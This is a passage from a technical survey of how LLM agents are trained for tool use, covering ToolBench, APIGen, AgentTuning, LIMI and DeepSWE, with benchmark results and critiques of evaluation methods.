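The first call succeeds. The call for a forecast by city fails twice, and ChatGPT gives up. The software goes back to the point just after the first call and adds a message with a note that previous attempts have failed, a list of the calls already tried from that point, and an instruction to try a different one. ChatGPT now looks up the coordinates, and a different forecast function accepts them. The dataset keeps only the path that led to the answer.

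This is a depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before starting another. It suits the purpose because one good path per request is enough, and a search that advanced many paths in parallel would use most of its calls on unfinished ones. A textbook version would also generate several possible calls at each step and have the model rank them. The researchers skipped the ranking because the first candidate usually ranked highest. When ChatGPT never gives up, the search is identical to the ordinary loop and needs no extra calls.

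Going back rewinds the text but does not undo earlier calls. If one of those calls booked a hotel room, going back would not cancel the booking. The method therefore works best with services that look things up, and is a poor fit for agents that cancel orders.

ChatGPT completed 35.3% of a set of trial requests with the ordinary loop, 44.5% when it could repeat the loop until its total cost matched the search's, and 63.8% with the search. On the hardest multi-tool requests, the figures were 27.6%, 34.6% and 62.8%, so the benefit came from more than extra attempts. The researchers ran the search on all their requests and kept 126,486 solved examples, about 64% of the total. Building the dataset, ToolBench, took 469,585 real API calls.

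### ToolLLaMA's scores and the decay of live services

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 on ToolBench for two epochs, or passes through the data. They doubled the model's context window to 8,192 tokens and shortened any response over 1,024 tokens. ChatGPT judged whether each attempt passed:

| Model | Pass rate in the ordinary loop | Pass rate with search |
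|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT (the teacher) | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| ToolLLaMA, 7B | 29.0% | 66.7% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna and Alpaca were also fine-tuned from LLaMA, but on general conversation and instructions. ToolLLaMA scored slightly higher than its teacher model when both could search, and 11 points lower when neither could.

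ToolLLaMA did no worse with unfamiliar tools. It passed 57.0% of single-tool requests when it had trained on the tools involved and 62.0% when the tools came from categories absent from its training. It had never trained on the catalogue used in Gorilla's Hugging Face test, but when given the correct documentation, it got 88.8% of the calls right, compared with 89.3% for Gorilla. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to use functions from their descriptions.

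The reported pass rates have been harder to reproduce. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the test some months later in *StableToolBench*, and every method they tried scored noticeably lower than Qin and colleagues had reported. They then sent a test call to each of ToolBench's APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Some services had disappeared, and others now required authorisation that the benchmark's key did not provide.

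The scoring was also unreliable. The judge, a version of GPT-3.5, first decided whether a task was solvable, and any attempt at an unsolvable task passed automatically. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT six times on the same 200 tasks, three times in the ordinary loop and three times with search. In each run, the judge rated only 16 to 22 answers as solving the task. The pass rate was 32–38% for the ordinary loop and 47–55% for search, mainly because the judge labelled many more tasks unsolvable after seeing the search runs. The tasks were identical, so this part of search's apparent advantage was an artefact of the scoring.

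For a repeatable test, Guo and colleagues replaced the live services with a virtual server. It first looks for a stored response to the same call, then tries the real service, and as a last resort has GPT-4 Turbo invent a plausible response from the documentation. They also used three language models to select 765 solvable tasks from the original 1,100, and made GPT-4 Turbo the judge:

| Model | Ordinary loop | With search |
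|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (June 2023 version) | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| ToolLLaMA | 33.9 | 46.6 |

Search still helps every model, but ToolLLaMA now gains 13 points from it instead of 38, and it is 16 points behind its teacher instead of 2 ahead. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) rescored the original project's recorded runs with GPT-4o as the judge, and those scores were also much lower than the published ones, though the models' ranking stayed the same. So ToolLLaMA's training worked, but the claim that it matched ChatGPT depended on a lenient judge.

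*LiveMCPBench* (2025) lists ToolBench among the tests whose tools often stop working because their interfaces change. Researchers who still use ToolBench's tasks tend to use the stabilised version, as *Notation Matters* (2026) does in its comparison of data formats. These failures matter less for training, which uses the recorded responses, but once a function stops running, nobody can use it to extend or recheck the data.

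### APIGen's three checks

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) at Salesforce ran into this problem with *APIGen* because they took most of its functions from ToolBench. They removed APIs that had faulty documentation, took no parameters or failed to respond, which left 3,539 of the 16,464. They then added 134 Python functions, for a total of 3,673 executable APIs in 21 categories.

The generator received one or more of these functions and a few examples, and wrote requests together with the calls that should answer them. There were four types of request, because each could need one call or several parallel calls, and could come with one function or several to choose from. The generators were four open-weight models, so the data, like Granite's, avoided the legal doubts about OpenAI's output.

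Every example then went through three checks. The shop's parcel-tracking function can illustrate them. Suppose the generator produces this:

```json
{"query": "When will parcels ZX-902 and ZX-915 arrive?",
 "answers": [{"name": "track_parcel",
              "arguments": {"tracking_code": "ZX-902"}}]}
```

The format check parses the JSON and confirms that `track_parcel` and its argument exist in the list of functions. The example passes, but it would have failed if the generator had named the argument `parcel_id`.

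The execution check runs the call. The tracking service returns a delivery date, so the example passes again. A call that used a tracking code of the wrong type or timed out would have failed.

The semantic check uses another language model to judge whether the calls do what the user wanted, based on the request, the available functions, the calls and their results. If the request mentions two parcels and the answer tracks only one, the example fails and Salesforce discards it. Running the call would not catch this error, because the call itself is correct.

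The team aimed for 40,000 examples from each generator. The results for three of them show how much the checks removed:

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat, 236B | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 |

The checks matter more for weaker generators. Even among calls that ran without an error, the third check rejected 32% from DeepSeek-Coder, 21% from Mixtral-8x22B and 6% from DeepSeek-V2-Chat.

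Salesforce released the roughly 60,000 passing examples from the two strongest generators, under a licence that allows commercial use with attribution. Three people inspected 600 of them and found problems in 28 (4.7%), such as an inaccurate value or an unnecessary call. If that rate holds throughout, the dataset contains about 2,800 flawed examples.

The team also made 8,000 training examples in which the model should not make a call. It took finished examples, removed either the function the request needed or one of that function's required parameters, and changed the answer to an empty call or a short explanation.

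### What the xLAM models gained

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, on eight 40-gigabyte A100 processors. They called the results xLAM, for "large action model". In June 2024, when the Berkeley leaderboard still tested only single requests, they scored as follows:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4 version using function calling | 85.88 | 5 |
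| xLAM-7B | 85.65 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, using function calling | 82.94 | 11 |
| xLAM-1B | 74.41 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.88 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5, the larger starting model | 40.41 | 45 |

The larger model, xLAM-7B, more than doubled its starting model's score. The comparison with GPT-4o is less meaningful, because Salesforce based the four types of training request on the leaderboard's categories. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-4o was not trained for this particular test.

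To test how much the checks helped, the team put rejected examples back into the training data. Adding examples that had failed the semantic or execution check lowered both models' scores, and the smaller model's score fell more. Because the experiment mixed bad data with good, it doesn't show how a model trained entirely on unchecked data would have performed.

### Variety as well as correctness

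Once most examples are correct, other properties of the data start to matter. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) studied how users phrase their requests and which values appear as arguments, two properties that earlier projects had mostly ignored. Without intervention, a generator tends to produce obvious values. For example, in ToolACE, a dataset of about 20,000 examples built on invented API descriptions, most currency arguments are US dollars.

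Their method first chooses a function and its arguments and then writes a request to match. For the arguments and again for the request, a language model proposes several candidates. Software scores each candidate c by how much it would add to the variety of the existing set E:

gain(c) = V(E ∪ {c}) − V(E)

Here V is any measure of a set's variety, such as the number of distinct word sequences in it. If the set already contains "How much is Apple stock worth?", adding "How much is Intel stock worth?" raises V only a little, while adding "I bought Intel at 30, am I up?" raises it more. The software keeps the best valid candidates and repeats the process.

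Greenstein and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on 1,793 examples of their own and on samples of the same size from ToolACE and APIGen. The three models scored 85.2, 77.8 and 77.1, respectively, on the Berkeley leaderboard's expert-written single-turn tasks. A manual check of 100 requests from each set found them about equally correct, so errors in the data probably don't explain the gap. The gap may not come from variety alone, because the new data also gave the model harder lists of functions to choose from, with wrong functions that closely resembled the right one. APIGen's data still produced the best results on requests that no function could satisfy. The researchers did not test whether the advantage would persist with 20,000 or 60,000 examples.

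Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GENESISFUNC*, aimed for variety in the situations themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both a user and an assistant, in single requests, longer conversations and cases with mismatched tools or invalid values. Another copy tracks the situations already covered and steers the next dialogue towards new ones, and another picks the best of four drafts. Unlike Salesforce, the researchers never run the functions. A program checks the format and GPT-4o checks the meaning. People spent about 15 hours correcting the roughly 5% of dialogues that looked doubtful. More than 80% of the errors left after the automatic checks were in argument values rather than the choice of function.

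The researchers report that Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on this data, outperforms other open models of similar size on the Berkeley leaderboard and two other tests. They took all 1,000 of their functions from the leaderboard's test set, so the other two results are better evidence that the model can handle new functions. The project suggests that careful review can replace execution when the function descriptions are reliable, though it remains unclear what execution would have added.

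### Hermes, and how much of the gain is format

Anyone who wants to start without building a pipeline can download Nous Research's Hermes Function-Calling V1 dataset from Hugging Face. Its synthetic conversations include function descriptions, calls, results and final replies, along with exercises in extracting structured data. The associated format writes each call as a JSON object between a pair of tags that a harness can easily find.

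Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, used the dataset to fine-tune several small models on one A100 processor. They were studying an unusual architecture but also trained ordinary models for comparison. Before any instruction training, Llama-3.2-3B made correct calls on 0.3% of the tasks in API-Bank, a test made up mostly of single calls. After fine-tuning, it got 68.5% right. The share of its outputs that software could parse as calls rose from 0.3% to 99.7%, so the model had largely learned to produce calls in the expected form.

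The same model did not learn to use the results of earlier calls in later ones. On NESTful, which tests this skill, its success rate fell from 14.6% to 9.5%.

Results for untuned models suggest that format accounts for much of the gain in other studies too. Three of the 2026 papers tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it, on the leaderboard's expert-written tasks. Xu, Deng and colleagues measured 84.0, Greenstein and colleagues 38.3 and Popescu and colleagues 26.8. The sets of tasks differed slightly, but scores on parallel calls alone also varied widely, at 87.5, 48.5 and 0. The most likely cause is a difference in the prompts or in the output that the scoring software accepted. A rise from 38.3 to 85.2 after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of how much better the model became at choosing functions. The seven-point lead over ToolACE's and APIGen's data is more informative,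 since all three models were trained on the same amount of data and evaluated on the same test.

Fine-tuning a model for function calling also brings smaller gains than it did in 2024. In the GenesisFunc tests, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 88.6 before extra training, higher than the 84.6 scored by Salesforce's specialised xLAM-8B.

### Conversations with a simulated user

Each APIGen example contains one request and the calls that answer it. But in a real conversation, a customer may leave out the order number, change their mind, or ask for something the shop's policy forbids, and the agent has to respond to each new message. To produce training data for such conversations, the pipeline needs a user who can reply to the agent.

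In 2025, Salesforce extended APIGen with APIGen-MT, which generates conversations between a customer and an agent. The pipeline first drafts and checks a blueprint containing the customer's situation and the function calls that would resolve it. One language model then plays the customer, revealing details gradually, while another plays the agent. Because the blueprint defines the correct outcome, software can discard conversations that end differently. Salesforce trained its xLAM-2 models on this data. The design closely resembles tau-bench, and the models' skill may not transfer far beyond that benchmark, since xLAM-2 has low scores for web search and memory on the Berkeley leaderboard.

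A conversation can end well and still contain bad decisions. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. A call exchanging both items would pass an execution check because the shop's software would accept it. The teacher model may also use an order number that appears in the full log but that the agent has not yet seen, and a student model that copies such a call learns to guess.

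Successful conversations can also be too simple. Of 34,772 candidates, 41% contained at most two decisions worth training on, and only 10% contained a sound decision after a genuine error. Hu and colleagues therefore generate extra tasks around rare patterns, such as a failed customer lookup followed by a second attempt with a name and postcode.

Besides tool results, they also exclude from the loss any of the agent's own calls that failed or relied on information the agent could not see. The failed call and its error message stay in the text, but the loss counts only the recovery that follows, so the student can learn to repair a mistake without learning to make it.

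The researchers fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on between 11,600 and 19,900 conversations, with one epoch of SFT and no reinforcement learning. Three of them scored as follows before and after:

| Starting model | tau-bench | tau2-bench | Berkeley leaderboard (selected categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 → 44.2 | 19.2 → 69.2 | 62.9 → 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.9 → 51.1 | 25.0 → 74.2 | 67.3 → 78.6 |
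| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.4 → 66.8 | 28.3 → 84.2 | 77.6 → 80.9 |

On tau2-bench, the newer version with the telecom tasks, the largest model nearly reached the 84.8 reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gains are large, but the test was small. Its airline part had only 20 tasks, each run once, so a single task changed that part's score by five points. The airline tasks in the original tau-bench were also not new to the models.

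Skill at function calling was a poor predictor of performance in these conversations. EnvFactory-8B, an agent model from another project, scored 77.6 on the same leaderboard categories, one point below the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, but it scored 26.7 on tau2-bench, where the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 74.2.

Hu and colleagues also varied parts of their recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model. Masking unjustified calls raised the average over the three benchmarks by 2.8 points, but this result comes from single runs and is suggestive at best. Long conversations tend to dominate the loss because each becomes several training examples. With the same conversations and masks, giving every conversation equal weight raised the average more, from 59.9 to 68.0.

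In their last comparison, adding more examples of patterns already in the data lowered the model's average. It was 72.3 with 13,986 conversations, 70.6 with 14,819, and 69.4 with 15,805.

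## AgentTuning and LIMI: how few trajectories are enough

The function-calling datasets in the previous section contain thousands of examples, most of them short. Two other projects tested the effect of training on far fewer examples, each a complete trajectory. In 2023, AgentTuning, from Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai, trained Llama 2 models on 1,866 trajectories. In 2025, LIMI, from a group of Chinese universities and institutes, trained one of Z.ai's models on 78. Both reported large gains, but it is hard to tell how much the models learned from the trajectories and how much they could already do. The answer affects who can turn an open-weight model into an agent, since almost anyone can collect 78 examples.

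### AgentTuning's 1,866 trajectories

Most earlier work on agents had relied on prompts written for one task. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to train an open model that could handle many kinds of task. The six they chose were household chores in a text simulation, online shopping, website navigation, and work with a knowledge graph, a Linux system and a database. Four already had a training set of instructions. For the other two, the researchers either adapted an existing set of database questions or had GPT-4 invent tasks.

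GPT-4 then attempted the tasks, writing out its reasoning before each action, and GPT-3.5 did some of the website navigation to save money. Each attempt received a score between 0 and 1. The researchers kept only perfect attempts, except in website navigation, where they accepted scores of two-thirds or higher because the task was so hard. They started with 35,341 instructions and ended with 1,866 trajectories, which averaged 5.2 turns. Household chores averaged 13.5 turns, while each website navigation trajectory was a single step.

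Because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, Zeng and colleagues scaled the scores on each one to average 1 across all the models they evaluated. On this scale, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.96 on the six kinds of task when trained on the filtered trajectories and 1.34 when trained on unfiltered ones. On six other kinds of task, including science experiments and a card game, it scored 0.65 and 0.47, respectively.

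Agent trajectories made up only a fifth of the training mixture. The rest was ordinary conversation with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, taken from a public collection called ShareGPT. The training loss was

J = − η · E_agent[ln p(y | x)] − (1 − η) · E_general[ln p(y | x)]

where each E is an average over one of the two datasets, p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded response, and η is 0.2. The researchers had tried values of η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and picked the one that did best on the unseen kinds of task. This makes the later results on those tasks slightly flattering, because the same tasks had helped to choose the recipe.

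They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 and called the results AgentLM. They also trained models on each half of the mixture alone:

| Training | 7B, seen tasks | 7B, unseen tasks | 70B, seen tasks | 70B, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Trajectories only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Both (AgentLM) | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

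For comparison, GPT-3.5 scored 1.59 on the seen tasks and 1.49 on the unseen ones, and GPT-4 scored 2.75 and 2.13. The 7B model's success rate on household chores rose from 2% to 84%, higher than GPT-4's 78%. So 1,866 trajectories were enough to teach a small model six kinds of task, as long as the test tasks were of those same kinds.

The trajectories helped much less with anything else. On unseen tasks, nearly all of the 7B model's improvement came from the conversations, which raised its score to 0.64 without any trajectories. The 13B model scored slightly higher with conversations alone (0.81) than with both (0.78). Training on trajectories alone cut the 7B model's score on unseen tasks to less than a quarter of its level before training, and its score on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 0.63 to 0.22. Only the 70B model clearly improved on unseen tasks when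 trajectories were added to the conversations, gaining 0.42.

*AgentBank* (2024), a project with more than 50,000 trajectories, similarly attributes AgentLM's results on unseen tasks largely to better instruction following. Zeng and colleagues speculate that Llama 2 already had the ability to act as an agent and that training activated it. Most of Llama 2's failures were elementary, such as repeating an action or choosing one that didn't exist. In one case, the 70B model got an error from a function call and told the user to implement the function. Their explanation fits the 70B model fairly well but the 7B model poorly, because an agent skill that training had merely activated should have helped with the unseen tasks too.

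When *FireAct* appeared in 2023, agents usually needed worked examples in every prompt. *FireAct* removed that need by fine-tuning on a strong model's trajectories, which came from several tasks and prompting methods. For some trajectories, the researchers prompted the strong model to reflect after the sixth and tenth rounds, so that the training data would also include examples of changing direction when a search was failing.

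*Agent-FLAN* (2024) aimed to stop models from producing tool calls in the wrong format or inventing actions. Earlier training data included conversations without tools and tasks with tools, but not requests for a tool when none was available or ordinary conversation when tools were listed. Adding examples of both missing cases greatly reduced the errors and kept the model's score high on T-Eval, a test of tool use.

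### How LIMI's 78 samples were made

By 2025, open-weight models were far better agents than Llama 2. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started from the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 and aimed to show that an agent's skill comes from careful selection of examples rather than their number.

LIMI took 60 of its 78 requests from the work of software developers and researchers, basing many of the research requests on academic papers, including the team's own. The other 18 came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. The team sampled 100 pull requests from each of 100 popular GitHub projects and had GPT-5 turn them into tasks, leaving out changes of more than 1,200 tokens and those that affected only documentation. Four doctoral students checked whether each task matched the original change. This produced several thousand usable tasks, from which the team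 chose the 18 that best fitted its two subjects, collaborative programming and research.

The same four students then worked through all 78 requests with GPT-5 in SII CLI, a command-line harness from the same research group. They repeated each task until it succeeded. The finished trajectories include the students' comments, so the model could learn from corrections made during the task.

These samples average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000, while AgentTuning trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. The 78 samples contain about 3.3 million tokens altogether, so there was more to learn from than one would expect from so few samples.

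The hardware needed also depends little on the amount of data. At a rule-of-thumb 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a 355-billion-parameter model takes about 5.7 terabytes of memory, or at least 71 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

### The results on AgencyBench and elsewhere

The main test was AgencyBench, which at the time had ten tasks divided into 49 subtasks. One task is to build a chat program in C++ and keep adding features, and another is to identify basketball players from a list of clues. The overall score averages the share of requirements met in the first response, the share of requests completed within the three rounds allowed, and a measure of how many rounds were left over.

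Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three public datasets with the same training settings. The last column below is an average of the paper's scores on seven other benchmarks, which cover customer service, general coding, data science and scientific computing:

| Training data | Samples | AgencyBench | Seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GLM-4.5) | – | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |
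| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| AFM web agent | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| AFM code agent | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |

LIMI's lead over the model trained on 10,000 samples is 25.7 points. The paper's headline figure of 53.7% is the relative difference.

LIMI's gain over GLM-4.5 is 28.4 points on AgencyBench but only 3.4 on the other benchmarks. Among those, the score on tau2-bench's retail tasks improved the most, from 36.8 to 45.6, and one of the two scientific computing scores did not change. Under the heading of generalization, the paper reports a rise from 43.0 to 57.2, but these averages include the three AgencyBench scores. LIMI's average also seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the calculation that gives 43.0 for GLM-4.5 gives 54.0 for LIMI.

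Some of the remaining 3.4 points may come from familiarity with the harness, SII CLI. When Xiao and colleagues reran the seven benchmarks without it, GLM-4.5 scored 48.7 and LIMI about 50, though the retail score fell from 52.6 to 49.1 after training. GLM-4.5 had scored more than six points lower with SII CLI, and training on 78 trajectories recorded in SII CLI recovered about half of that difference.

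### Whether selection explains the gain

The comparison with larger datasets doesn't isolate the effect of careful selection, because the datasets differ in other ways too. LIMI's samples match AgencyBench in subject and harness, and they come from a different teacher than the rest. Training on two of the three other datasets made GLM-4.5 worse at AgencyBench, and training on the two largest made it worse at the other benchmarks as well. The experiment therefore shows that thousands of unsuitable examples can damage a model that is already good, but it didn't test the effect of thousands of suitable ones.

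Xiao and colleagues could have isolated the effect of selection by training on 78 tasks drawn at random from the several thousand they had generated, and the effect of quantity by then training on 500 or 5,000 from the same pool. SERA and OpenThoughts-Agent, which later sections cover, did measure what thousands of trajectories add. When OpenThoughts-Agent compared sources of training tasks in 2026, AgentTuning's tasks ranked poorly.

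The benchmark is also very close to the training data. Many of the same people built both, and GAIR, the research group behind the project, describes AgencyBench as "in-domain" on the model's download page. The paper illustrates its requests with a project to program the board game Gomoku, which is also AgencyBench's third task. Some of the training requests came from the group's own papers, including one that introduced a dataset called DynToM and one on finding datasets, and AgencyBench has a task on each. This doesn't prove that a test task was in the training data, but it makes an improvement on AgencyBench weak evidence of general skill.

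AgencyBench has since grown to 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, which take about 90 tool calls and a million tokens each. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on it, but not LIMI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 56.5%. The best open-weight model was GLM-4.6, the successor to LIMI's starting model, with 38.6%. Li, Shi and colleagues also found that models perform best in their own developer's harness or one they were optimized for, which supports the suspicion that LIMI benefited from testing in SII CLI.

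The most informative evidence is a set of results in which the data stayed the same and the starting model changed. GAIR and Xiao and colleagues trained five models on the 78 samples:

| Starting model | AgencyBench before | AgencyBench after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.6 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 17.0 | 34.3 | 17.3 |
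| GLM-4.5, 355B | 45.1 | 73.5 | 28.4 |

After training, Qwen3-8B still failed almost every task, even those close to its training data. On other benchmarks, the three Qwen models gained between 0.6 and 1.9 points. Data selection can't explain these differences, because every model was trained on the same samples.

Besides its size, GLM-4.5 had the advantage that Z.ai had already trained it for agent work. Xiao and colleagues themselves note that Z.ai relied on large-scale synthetic data and a great deal of computing power. Because the 78 samples were added after that training, the result can't show that 78 samples are enough on their own to make an agent.

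### Eliciting a skill and installing one

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that the starting model already has or install one that it lacks. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call the first eliciting and the second teaching.

Test scores alone can't show whether training brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. A model that writes its calls in the wrong format scores zero whether or not it could have planned the task, so a hidden skill and a missing one look alike before training. After training, a model of either kind may score higher. For example, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were about one point apart on AgencyBench before training and ten points apart after it, probably because the larger model had more skill to bring out.

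Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model takes from its training data. As training goes through the examples for the first time, the software records the loss on each one just before the model learns from it. It then subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

EDL stands for excess description length. The sum runs over the n training examples, ℓ is the model's loss on example i after training on the first i − 1 examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new data. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

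Suppose two models train on 100 examples, and both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and finish at 1 bit. The first model drops to 1 bit after five examples. Its excess over the final loss is 2 bits on each of those five and zero on the rest, so its EDL is 10 bits. The second model improves steadily over the whole set, with an average excess of 1 bit, so its EDL is 100 bits. Both reach the same final loss, but the first model needed a tenth of the information. A large improvement from very few bits suggests that the model had most of the skill before fine-tuning.

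The method has limits for agents. Loss also drops quickly at first when a model is only learning the required format, so researchers would have to separate that drop from the one caused by learning the skill. The method also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which isn't true when the training set is 78 hand-picked projects and the test is a benchmark of other tasks. And the loss measures how well a model predicts a teacher's next token, which is only loosely related to finishing a task.

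This distinction matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent skill with little data and computing power, while a skill that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. An open-weight model's low score at release is therefore poor evidence of what it could do after someone else fine-tunes it slightly.

### 500 trajectories on a small model

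*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a similar amount of data does for a much smaller model. It tests whether a model can build tools, not only call them. The model gets a description of what users need and has to write the interface and working code of a server that offers suitable tools. A separate agent then tries to complete tasks with those tools. The final score measures how close this agent comes to its performance with a set of reference tools.

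For training, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced about 1,000 trajectories in which it wrote a server, ran it and repaired the errors. The researchers kept the 500 that met their standards and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-8B for three epochs. No server appeared in both training and test, so this is a stricter test of new skill than LIMI's.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct interface format | Servers that start | Final score |
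|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 68.6% | 1.2% | 0.012 |
| One attempt, after training | 82.6% | 4.7% | 0.026 |
| Up to ten steps with feedback, before | 71.8% | 69.4% | 0.336 |
| Up to ten steps with feedback, after | 90.6% | 77.7% | 0.399 |

In a single attempt, fine-tuning raised the final score by 0.014, which more than doubled it but left it close to zero. The model got noticeably better at the format but only barely better at writing a server that runs. Giving the untrained model a harness where it could run its code and read the error messages raised the score by 0.324. Fine-tuning added 0.063 in that harness. Qwen3-14B, with no extra training, scored 0.453 in the same harness, more than the fine-tuned 8B model.

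So Qwen3-8B could already repair a broken server to some extent, and training on the trajectories made it somewhat better at this. The training did not teach it to write a correct server at the first attempt. The comparison with LIMI is rough because the tasks, teacher and sample lengths differ, but the small gain is consistent with the effect of LIMI's own data on the same model.

A small model can gain as much from training as a larger one, or more. *AgentBank* reports larger improvements for the weaker Llama 2 than for Mistral and Llama 3, but it used tens of thousands of trajectories. A weak model may have more to learn and need far more data to learn it.

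### What experiment would tell them apart

LIMI's trajectories came from GPT-5, so GLM-4.5 could have learned new skills from them. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, removes the stronger teacher. GLM-4.6 worked through chains of up to five related pull requests from nine software projects, carrying its own changes from one stage to the next. GLM-4.6 also served as the judge, comparing each result with the human developers' change. It gave up to three rounds of feedback and discarded any attempt that scored below 0.8 out of 1.

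This left 239 trajectories, averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on these trajectories, which it had generated itself, raised its score on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, by a relative 47%. GLM-4.6 must have been capable of every step in its training data, which strongly suggests that fine-tuning elicited abilities it already had. However, the judge's feedback drew on the human developers' solutions, so some information came from outside the model.

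A more decisive experiment would give the original GLM-4.5, before LIMI's fine-tuning, a complete worked example in its prompt and let it attempt each test task a few hundred times. If it sometimes solved tasks that LIMI solves regularly, training mostly made an existing skill more reliable. If it never solved a task that LIMI solves, training may have added a new skill, although a better prompt might still let the original model solve it.

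The researchers would then train one copy of the model on its own successful attempts and another on GPT-5's, using the same tasks, the same number of tokens and no feedback from reference solutions. If both copies improved equally, GPT-5's attempts would have added little beyond what GLM-4.5 could already do. If only the second copy began to solve the tasks that the original had failed on every attempt, it would have learned something new from GPT-5's trajectories.

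Repeating the training on a GLM-4.5 checkpoint from before Z.ai's agent training would show how much the effect of the 78 samples depends on that earlier training. The test tasks should come from another research group and run in a harness that is not in the training data. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to use SII CLI would look like a better agent.

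## DeepSWE: learning by trial in live environments

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own trajectories during training, whereas those in the previous sections were finished before training began. DeepSWE, released in July 2025 by the Agentica research team and the cloud company Together AI, is a useful example because its developers published their data, code and logs. They trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks without any trajectories from a teacher model.

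### One update, step by step

The tasks came from *R2E-Gym* (2025), a collection of programming problems from real projects. Each problem has its own container, a sealed-off copy of the project in which an agent can run and change the code. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that the team left out any project that also appears in SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose a task is to repair a function that rejects 29 February as a date. The training software starts eight copies of the container, and the model works separately in each. The model can run shell commands, search the code, view and edit files, and submit its work. Because the software samples each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the eight attempts soon diverge. In one, the model searches for the function by name, and in another it opens file after file.

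At the end of each attempt, the software runs a selection of the project's tests. Some failed before the repair and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass. The reward r is 1 if all of them pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

The software then computes an advantage for each attempt, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same task:

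Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ rⱼ, summed over all j other than i

G is the number of attempts, here eight. If two of them pass, the advantages are:

| Attempts | Reward | Average of the other seven | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two that pass | 1 | 1/7 = 0.14 | +0.86 |
| The six that fail | 0 | 2/7 = 0.29 | −0.29 |

If seven had passed, each would have had an advantage of only 0.14 and the single failure would have had −1, so unusual results have more effect on training.

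Leaving aside a limit on how far one update can move a probability, the loss is

L = − (1/C) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₙ mᵢₙ · ln p(hᵢₙ | x, hᵢ₁, …, hᵢ,ₙ₋₁)

This is the SFT loss from the first section, with each attempt weighted by its advantage and the total divided by a constant C. The mask m again leaves out tokens that came from tools. Reducing this loss makes the model's tokens more probable in passing attempts and less probable in failing ones.

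For example, suppose the model is initially equally likely to search for the function or browse the files. Four attempts search and four browse, and the only two that pass are ones that searched. The advantages sum to 2 × 0.86 − 2 × 0.29 = 1.14 for the searching attempts and −1.14 for the browsing attempts. With an invented step size of 0.1, the probability of searching rises from 50% to 52.9%. If one attempt in each group had passed, both sums would be zero and the probability would stay at 50%.

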